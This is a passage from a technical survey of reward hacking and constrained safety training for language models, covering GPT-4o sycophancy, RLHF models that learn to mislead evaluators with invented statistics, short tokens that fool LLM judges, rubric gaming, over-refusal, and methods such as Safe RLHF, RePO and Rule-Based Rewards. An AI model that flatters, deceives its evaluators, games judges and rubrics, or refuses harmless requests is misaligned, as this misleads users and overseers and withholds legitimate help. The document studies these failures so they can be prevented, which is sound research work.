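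The tests before release missed the problem. The update generally scored well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. Those results were a poor check on the update because they came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used as a reward in training it.

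OpenAI knows from its own records what it changed and what its tests showed, but it is less certain about the cause. In what it calls an early assessment, it says it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. To see how this could happen, suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point for an answer that endorses a user's mistake, and the thumbs signal adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, endorsing the mistake changes the total reward by −0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it changes the total by +0.2, so training encourages it.

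OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, instead blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes together, so it couldn't show which mattered most. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect. Chatbot Arena voters' preference for agreement makes the thumbs signal a plausible cause, but doesn't prove that it was one.

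OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives results for these repairs. A developer can test for sycophancy by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion from the user, and counting how often the answer changes to match the opinion.

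### Wording that persuades

Labellers can sometimes recognise flattery, but a convincing argument for a wrong answer is harder to detect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, the first learned from people's judgements of such arguments and the second from Chatbot Arena votes.

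Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. Training with the first reward model raised their approval rate for the policy's answers by 6.0 points, and training with the second raised it by 9.4, but the answers were hardly more accurate.

| Reward model | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
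| Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they had not simply become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the effect.

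In one example, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing. Before training, it gave a vague argument about publishers saving money. After training, it invented statistics about economic benefits, which led an evaluator to accept the answer. The trained model also contradicted itself less, which removed a clue that evaluators had relied on.

Developers can detect this by mixing questions with known answers into the labelling and tracking how often labellers approve wrong answers. Reading a few answers may not help, because they can persuade developers too. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models in Wen and colleagues' study.

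One repair is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a study in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the last. Fresh labels help only with faults that labellers can see.

Labellers therefore need help as well. A model can split the task into smaller questions or criticise the answer, or two models can debate it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Liu and colleagues found that labels from people with search engines and AI assistants improved their reward model much more than unaided labels did, but no policy had been trained to make the responses being labelled persuasive to those people.

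### Text that fools a model judge

A model judge can accept text that wouldn't persuade any person. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, which compared each response with a correct reference answer. The policy learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them as correct. The clearest warning sign was that the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply.

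Other judges made the same mistake. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, and Claude 4 only 0.5%. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped considerably, but asking the judge to reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

Zhao and colleagues tried a repair that resembles training on counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the feature that the judge should learn to use or ignore. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 training questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. On another set of reasoning questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" 2.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a judge trained from the same base model on only the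 ordinary data. The new judge still agreed closely with people on normal answers (kappa 0.90).

The training examples contained none of the test phrases, so the repair generalised to some extent. A 32-billion-parameter version trained the same way still accepted a single full stop or comma about 5% of the time on those questions. A policy that writes thousands of responses during training could find and exploit even a weakness that small.

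### Meeting the rubric without improving the answer

Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question requires an answer to state the daily limit and warn against taking a second medicine that contains paracetamol. A weak judge may accept an answer that gives only the limit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that many errors followed this pattern. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on a related topic.

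One study trained policies against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, it measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that three leading models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

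The stronger judge also reduced the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. But raters who did not use the rubric still preferred the starting policy, because even an accurate judge checks only the criteria in the rubric. For the judge to check facts, the rubric needs criteria that penalise false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria but did not test them.

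They also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. At intervals, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions, drew new answers and measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the score from the three leading models peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising. They trained only once in each setting, so the timing may vary.

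*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only when that criterion is kept. The method scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a group. This raises the chance of removing all three to 50%, and it improved results further.

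GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers separately. Late in training, Sonnet gave an 8-billion-parameter policy an average score of 50.4 on science questions without dropout and 57.4 with 50% dropout. On medical questions, the scores were 28.2 and 30.1. Scores still declined with dropout, but more slowly. On science questions, the policy without dropout had peaked at 67.5, so stopping training near step 200 would have worked better than continuing with dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training, and developers can combine this with dropout.

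### Does "proxy compression" explain these failures?

Wang, Tian and colleagues offer a single explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many features of an answer, such as its truth, tone and safety, but a reward model compresses them all into one score, so good and bad answers can receive the same score. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards the bad answers when they are easier to produce. Repeated retraining can also leave the policy and the reward model with the same blind spots.

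Compression alone does not make the policy worse. If the correct answer A and the overdose C receive the same score, the best policy under a KL penalty leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. C becomes more likely relative to A only if it scores higher or training reaches it more easily. Developers therefore need to know which features raise the score and how easily the policy produces them to predict what it will exploit.

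Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both factors by planting known biases in a judge. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed layout, a blessing or self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter policy, trained on two datasets with one bias at a time, learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs.

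The table covers the six runs in which exploitation occurred. It compares how often each feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|
| 0.53 | 478 |
| 0.57 | 460 |
| 0.86 | 301 |
| 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.02 | 68 |
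| 1.09 | 116 |

Policies generally found a bias sooner when the feature it favored already accompanied good answers. How easily the policy could produce the feature seemed to matter too. When asked directly, the policy produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and exploitation of the layout spread most slowly. Six runs with one small model are limited evidence, but the relationship can be tested on new biases before exploitation starts.

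The same experiment shows that a general benchmark can miss the damage. After training on instruction-following, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions with the self-praise bonus and 33.3 without it. But on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

Wang, Tian and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain why exploitation gets worse as models become more capable, but the evidence for this trend is mixed. They cite a study of 12 models in which larger models were more sycophantic. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose by about 25 points at every size. In Yang and colleagues' medical runs without dropout, the smallest policy had the largest share of criteria that the training judge accepted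 but the stronger model rejected, at 58% for 1.7 billion parameters compared with 40% for 8 billion. None of these results can clearly confirm or refute the hypothesis, because it doesn't specify when greater capability should increase or reduce exploitation.

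## Learning a cost model and enforcing a limit on it

The repairs so far are meant to make one score reflect everything people want. Developers can instead score harm separately. They fit a reward model $r$ to labels about helpfulness and a cost model $c$ to labels about harm, then train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost within a limit $\kappa$. This is the constrained problem from the first section, with a learned reward and a learned cost.

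Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) wrote that, to their knowledge, *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine such a constraint with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language models they used are old, but researchers still build on the method. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective, along with the reward and cost models that Dai's team released.

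### Giving the cost model a zero point

Dai and colleagues hired 70 crowdworkers, who first marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, violence or misinformation about safety. They then compared the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A labeller could therefore prefer the paracetamol answer C for its detail and still mark it as the most harmful, without having to decide how much detail makes up for an overdose.

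Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference. The researchers agreed with at least 90% of the labels from the separate questions and below 80% of those from the overall question.

The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the safety flags. Write $y_1$ for the more harmful of two answers and $y_2$ for the other, and let $h$ be $+1$ for an answer flagged as harmful and $-1$ for one flagged as safe. The loss on one pair is

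$$L = -\log s\bigl(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\bigr) - \log s\bigl(h_1\,c(y_1)\bigr) - \log s\bigl(h_2\,c(y_2)\bigr).$$

The comparison term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The flag terms compare each answer with an imaginary one whose cost is 0, exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful. Nobody has to write this boundary answer, because a safe or harmful flag already shows whether the real answer is better or worse than it.

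Suppose a cost model trained on data from labellers who know the daily limit scores A at −1.5, B at −2.0, C at +2.0 and the refusal D at −3.0. The loss on the pair of C and A is $0.03 + 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.36$. Adding 2 to every cost leaves the comparison term at 0.03 but moves A to the harmful side of zero, which raises the total loss to 1.02. The flags are needed to set the zero point because the comparison term depends only on the difference between costs.

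In the flag terms, $s(c)$ is the probability that a labeller flags an answer as harmful, so a cost limit of 0 still allows answers with a 50% chance of being flagged. Keeping that chance to at most 5% requires a cost below about −2.9, and only the refusal has one that low here. These probabilities are approximate because the comparisons also affect the scores.

On held-out labels, the cost models from three rounds of training ranked pairs of answers correctly 74% to 76% of the time. They classified answers as safe or harmful with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, then 84.5% and 85.9% after the researchers added prompts written to defeat the model, so the later models put about one answer in seven on the wrong side of the limit. Both the rankings and the safe-or-harmful labels seem necessary, because using an ordinary safety classifier's raw score as the cost reduced harm much less.

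### A multiplier in place of a fixed penalty

The simplest way to use the two models is to train on $r - \nu c$ with a fixed penalty weight $\nu$. With the earlier helpfulness scores (A 2.0, B 1.0, C 2.5, D −1.0), the combined scores are as follows.

| Penalty weight $\nu$ | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 2.48 | −0.97 | C, the overdose |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | A, the detailed correct answer |
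| 5 | 9.5 | 11.0 | −7.5 | 14.0 | D, the refusal |

Any weight between 1/7 and 2 selects A, but that range depends on the scales of both models, and the developer doesn't know it in advance. A fixed weight also doesn't depend on the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that training can keep favouring high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget.

The Lagrangian method, which Moskovitz and colleagues used to cap rewards, adjusts the weight during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

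$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\bigl(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-\kappa\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy breaks the limit, raising $\lambda$ makes its score as low as one likes, so only policies within the limit can win. Training alternates between three steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
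2. A reinforcement learning step makes answers with a high $r - \lambda c$ more probable. In the usual set-up, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, separate networks called critics predict future reward and future cost, so that training can judge whether an action did better or worse than expected on each.
3. The algorithm compares the average cost $\bar c$ with the limit and changes the multiplier.

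The standard update, given in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), moves the multiplier in proportion to the violation and never lets it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar c-\kappa)\}.$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01 and an average cost 5 points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 1.05. If the average is 5 points under the limit, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.95, which gives helpfulness more weight in training.

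Dai and colleagues instead multiply $\lambda$ by $e^{\alpha\lambda(\bar c-\kappa)}$, which keeps it positive. They estimate $\bar c$ from a moving average of recent costs, and divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce oversized updates. Under their rule, $\lambda$ changes slowly when it is small. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same 5-point violation raises it by only 0.0005, about a hundredth of the increase at $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda$ shrinks while the average cost is below the limit, it therefore takes a long time to grow back.

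### What Safe RLHF achieved

The team started from Alpaca-7B, an open model from 2023. In each of three rounds, they collected new labels, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the policy with PPO. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. One early version refused to name an ideal murder weapon but described suitable ones while explaining its refusal.

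To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less traded harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did.

On the team's own evaluation prompts, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also rated the final model much more helpful than Alpaca, by 364 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, so the drop in harmful answers didn't come merely from refusing more.

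The fall to 2.45% can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because every round added new prompts and labels. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, although the team had held them out. A better test of whether separate labels help used the same first-round answers with one overall preference per pair. Ordinary PPO training on those preferences noticeably improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

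### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. In the paracetamol example, this change allows the overdose again.

Let the policy give C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. Its average cost is $2p - 1.5(1-p) = 3.5p - 1.5$, which reaches the limit of zero at $p = 3/7$. The policy that maximises average reward under the limit therefore recommends an overdose 43% of the time. Its average reward is 2.21, compared with 2.0 for always giving A.

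The multiplier confirms that this is the optimum. A and C have the same combined score when $2.0 + 1.5\lambda = 2.5 - 2\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 1/7$. At that value both score 2.21, B scores 1.29 and D scores −0.57. A slightly lower multiplier makes C the best answer and a slightly higher one makes A the best, so training may swing between them unless a KL penalty smooths the change. The fixed weight of 1 in the table above gives A every time, so an adaptive multiplier can do worse than a fixed penalty that happens to be right.

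Developers can add a margin $d$ and require $\mathbb{E}[c] + d \le 0$. With a margin of 1, this becomes $3.5p - 1.5 \le -1$, which lowers the share of C to 14%. A margin of 1.5 removes C, but a margin of 3 leaves only the refusal. Dai and colleagues used no margin in the first round and a margin of 3 in the next two, but their costs covered a much wider range than those in the example.

Answer A's cost is below zero, so it offsets the cost of C in the average. If the cost model scored A at −4 instead of −1.5, the permitted share of C would rise to 67%, even though neither answer had changed. The flag terms in the loss encourage such low scores, because lowering the cost of an answer that every labeller flags as safe always reduces those terms. Only the comparisons and a penalty on large scores limit how low the cost goes. An average limit therefore lets a safe answer to one user offset an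 overdose for another, which labellers don't intend when they call A safe.

### Penalising each violation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. In its example, a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of +5. The average of −2.5 meets the limit, but the second answer is unsafe.

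Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces every negative cost with zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y) - \lambda\max\{c(x,y),\,0\}\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The average of these rectified costs is zero only if no answer exceeds the limit. In each batch, training considers only reward for answers within the limit and weighs reward against cost for the others. The weight $\lambda$ grows by the average violation and never falls, so the team caps it.

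In the paracetamol example, A keeps its score of 2.0 while C drops to $2.5 - 2\lambda$, so A wins once $\lambda$ passes 0.25. Increasing $\lambda$ further does not favour D, the refusal, because D earns nothing for being safer than required. The ordinary penalty $r - \nu c$ does reward that extra safety, and it selected D at $\nu = 5$. RePO still depends on the estimated costs. If the cost model wrongly gives both A and B a cost of 0.2, D wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 15.

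Peng and colleagues tested RePO on a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with an average limit did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They also compared complete training methods on Alpaca-7B, including SACPO, which uses DPO in separate stages for helpfulness and safety.

| Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 called safe |
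|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

In the Safe RLHF policy, a real model, low-cost answers compensated for high-cost ones. Its average cost was far below zero, even though 9.4% of its answers exceeded the limit. On the newer Llama 3.2 3B, RePO raised the share of answers within the limit from 41.6% to 91.5%, while Safe RLHF reached 76.7%.

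The first three columns of results use the same reward and cost models that RePO and Safe RLHF trained against, so they can't be used to detect answers that exploit those models. GPT-4's verdicts are a more independent check, but they cover a partly different set of prompts, so the gap between 96.1% and 72.0% doesn't measure exploitation directly. RePO was clearly ahead on both measures, but GPT-4 still judged 28% of its answers unsafe, so the method reduces violations but doesn't guarantee that every answer stays within the limit.

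Developers can also constrain the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that an average can hide rare catastrophes. They use a condition called first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the policy be no more likely to exceed any given cost than a comparison distribution is. They also weight parts of the distribution so that developers can focus on the worst outcomes.

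The strict condition can also restrict harmless changes. Suppose the comparison distribution comes from the earlier starting policy, which gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 30%, 40%, 1% and 29%. The new policy may give C at most 1% of the time, as intended. But it must also refuse (D) at least 29% of the time, because every other answer has a higher cost than a refusal. In 2025, Chittepu and colleagues had instead replaced the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee that the policy is safe.

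### Training without reinforcement learning

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computing power because it trains a reward model, a cost model and the policy. Researchers have therefore adapted DPO to the constrained problem.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the multiplier but replaces PPO with DPO. For a given $\lambda$, the method scores every answer in the dataset by $r - \lambda c$, draws new preference labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities for those scores, and trains the policy on those labels. It then measures the policy's average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats. At $\lambda = 0$, answer C has a 62% probability of being preferred to answer A. At $\lambda = 0.4$, C's score falls to 1.7, against 2.6 for A, so the probability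 drops to 29%. The method still needs fitted reward and cost models to make the new labels.

They tested it on Llama 2 7B with a cost limit of zero, using five answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The table gives averages and the spread of the costs.

| Model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
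| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Liu, Zheng and Sun consider the last policy the best because it has the highest reward among those that meet the limit. But its average cost is only just below zero, and its costs vary widely. If they are roughly normally distributed, nearly half of its answers exceed the limit. The version with $\lambda = 1$ has a somewhat lower reward but a much safer average cost. The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven, since the Safe RLHF policy started from an older model.

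SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), needs neither a reward model nor a cost model. It trains on ordinary preference pairs in which each answer also has a yes/no safety flag, as *Suan* (2026) describes. If labellers preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the preference before training. The loss also encourages a wider gap between the two answers when only one is safe.

This approach requires every answer to be safe, not just the average, so a very safe answer can't make up for a dangerous one. Kim and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, they can optimise this strict objective directly. They also report that the extra gap preserves the theoretical optimum, whereas *BSO* (2026) calls it a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the objective. Both claims can be true, since the gap may leave the best policy unchanged even if it isn't derived from the objective.

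SafeDPO reached nearly 100% safety in tests on a public safety dataset, but its developers acknowledge in their conference poster that this strictness makes the model more conservative. The reordering rule helps explain why, because it ranks any safe answer above any unsafe one. The refusal D therefore ranks above an otherwise excellent answer that a labeller flagged as unsafe over a minor point.

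### Graded harm in images and text

Yes/no safety labels work less well when a prompt contains an image. In *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), annotators looked at different parts of the same picture and disagreed about whether an answer was safe. The team therefore graded unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe, and still labelled helpfulness and safety preferences separately.

A classifier trained on the yes/no flags wrongly flagged 47% of safe answers, compared with 20% for one trained on the grades. But the classifier trained on grades missed 13% of harmful answers, while the other missed 7%. A team using such labels to enforce a limit would have to decide whether fewer needless refusals justify accepting more harmful answers.

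The images also had to matter to the judgement, because a cost model trained on data in which the picture changes little would learn to judge mostly by the text. Ji and colleagues compared how often models gave unsafe answers to the text of a prompt alone and to the text with its picture. For Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the picture raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 27.6% on their new dataset, but only from 4.0% to 10.8% on an earlier one.

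Training with a Lagrange multiplier was highly unstable, and Ji and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the labels, the settings or the method was the cause. They added a "budget bound" to stabilize training. The final method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%, which suggests that constrained training can work with images once it is stable.

### Applying the limit when the model answers

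Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and apply the trade-off when it generates an answer. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call their method LARA. It finds the multiplier once, from a small set of prompts:

1. The fixed policy gives several answers to each prompt, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, the algorithm weights each answer by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and computes the weighted average cost. This estimates the cost of the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$.
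3. The average cost can only fall or stay the same as $\lambda$ rises. The algorithm therefore tries a higher value if the average exceeds the limit and a lower one if it doesn't, halving the range each time.
4. For each new prompt, the developer draws N answers and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

With the starting probabilities from the dominance example, $\beta = 0.1$ and a limit of zero, the weighted share of C is 83% and the average cost is 1.4 at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the share falls to 13% and the cost to −1.0. The search settles at about $\lambda = 0.054$, where C again makes up 43%. This multiplier is lower than 1/7 because C is rare in the starting policy, which already keeps its share down. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share of C is only 29% at $\lambda = 0$, so the average cost is already below zero. The search therefore leaves the multiplier at zero,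 and the limit does not reduce the 29% overdose rate.

The guarantee applies to an ideal weighting of complete answers, which best-of-N approximates. For methods that steer the choice of every token instead, the multiplier is only a reasonable guess. The multiplier can also be wrong if real users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating it on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and choosing one of the higher values, but they don't analyse how well this works.

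On 1,024 test prompts, Llama 3.2 3B with LARA and best-of-N was more helpful than the SafeDPO policy and about as harmless, according to learned reward and cost models. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, LARA and SafeDPO were about equal, and changing the multiplier from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 barely changed LARA's results.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned evaluators, so it may have been rating overall quality both times. But the learned evaluators are models that Dai's team released, and their labels closely resemble those used for LARA's own scores. The evaluators and LARA's scores may therefore share errors that GPT-4o-mini doesn't make. Human safety flags on the same answers would help decide between these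 explanations.

A developer who already draws N complete answers can discard every answer with a cost above zero and return the most helpful of the rest, without needing an average limit. In the example, this means C is never returned, provided that the cost model gives it a cost above zero for the overdose. The developer still has to decide what to return when no answer passes.

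## Rules, rubrics and safety classifiers as constraints

Safe RLHF's cost model scores 14 kinds of harm with one number, so a developer can't tell from a high cost which requirement a response broke. Developers can instead write each requirement as a sentence, such as "do not make threats", and have a learned judge decide whether a response meets it. Constitutional AI used written principles to label comparisons, while the systems in this section use the judge's verdict more directly, as part of the reward or to block a response.

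### One judge for many rules

Sparrow was a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind built to answer factual questions using Google searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it, including rules against insults, claiming to have a body and giving medical advice. They turned the rules into a reward model.

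1. A rater received one rule and tried to get the chatbot to break it in conversation.
2. The rater then judged on a five-point scale whether it had. The researchers reduced the scale to yes or no and discarded the "unsure" answers.
3. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on ratings of 14,576 such conversations. The model reads a conversation and a rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot followed the rule.

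Because the rule is part of the input, one model can judge all 23. A separate preference model learned from raters' choices between responses. In training, the reward was a sum:

$$R = \tilde r_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde r_{\text{rule},i} - \text{penalties}.$$

The tildes mean that the researchers first brought the scores to a common scale. The penalties discouraged long or badly formatted responses.

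Sparrow also used best-of-8 to choose each reply. It scored each candidate by multiplying a preference score between 0 and 1 by the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. With 23 rules, a response that has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the rest has a geometric mean of $0.01^{1/23} \approx 0.82$, so almost certainly breaking one rule lowers its score by only 18%.

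Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. They also suspected that search results often supported bad medical advice. Finally, they suspected that many raters who chose between responses had never worked with the rules and may have picked responses that broke them, which would have led the preference model to reward what the rule model penalised.

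### Fitted weights on small statements

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards break a safety policy into smaller statements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* because they wanted more control than loosely instructed labellers gave them. Some labellers had favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. In the new method, a language model called the grader checks whether a response contains features such as a short apology or judgmental language. The policy specifies which of these features a good response should have. Refusals should be brief and should not lecture the user, and harmless requests should not be refused.

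1. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to refine the grader's instructions.
2. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of different quality. If the prompt called for a refusal, these could be an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determines their order, so nobody had to rank them.
3. A fitting procedure chose the weights that best reproduced this order.

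The total reward adds the weighted grades to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

$$R = r_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that statement $i$ is true. The loss on a pair of responses is $\max\{0,\ 1 + R(y_l) - R(y_w)\}$, which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the policy requires a refusal, but the helpfulness reward gives the forbidden answer 2.5 and the refusal −1.0. The weights then have to favour the refusal by 4.5 points. If the policy later finds a forbidden answer with a helpfulness reward of 5.0, that answer wins despite the rules.

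The researchers compared the resulting policy with two others, one trained only on helpfulness data and one trained on both helpfulness data and human safety labels.

| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-Based Rewards have the best F1 score, which weights the two percentages equally. A developer who cares more about avoiding forbidden content might still choose the human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from a public dataset, the grader found that the policy trained on human labels avoided forbidden content 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the rule-trained policy.

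The result for human labels also depended on how the team collected them. The first policy trained on these labels refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe prompts in its data included a refusal marked as bad. The team added more of these marked refusals before making the comparison. Rule-Based Rewards avoid this fault because they penalise an unnecessary refusal whenever one appears in training.

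The method needs a capable grader. On the hand-labelled responses, the smallest of four models classified the statements correctly 44% of the time, while the largest did so 94% of the time. Mu and colleagues expect the method to work less well for qualities that are hard to split into clear statements, such as good essay writing.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

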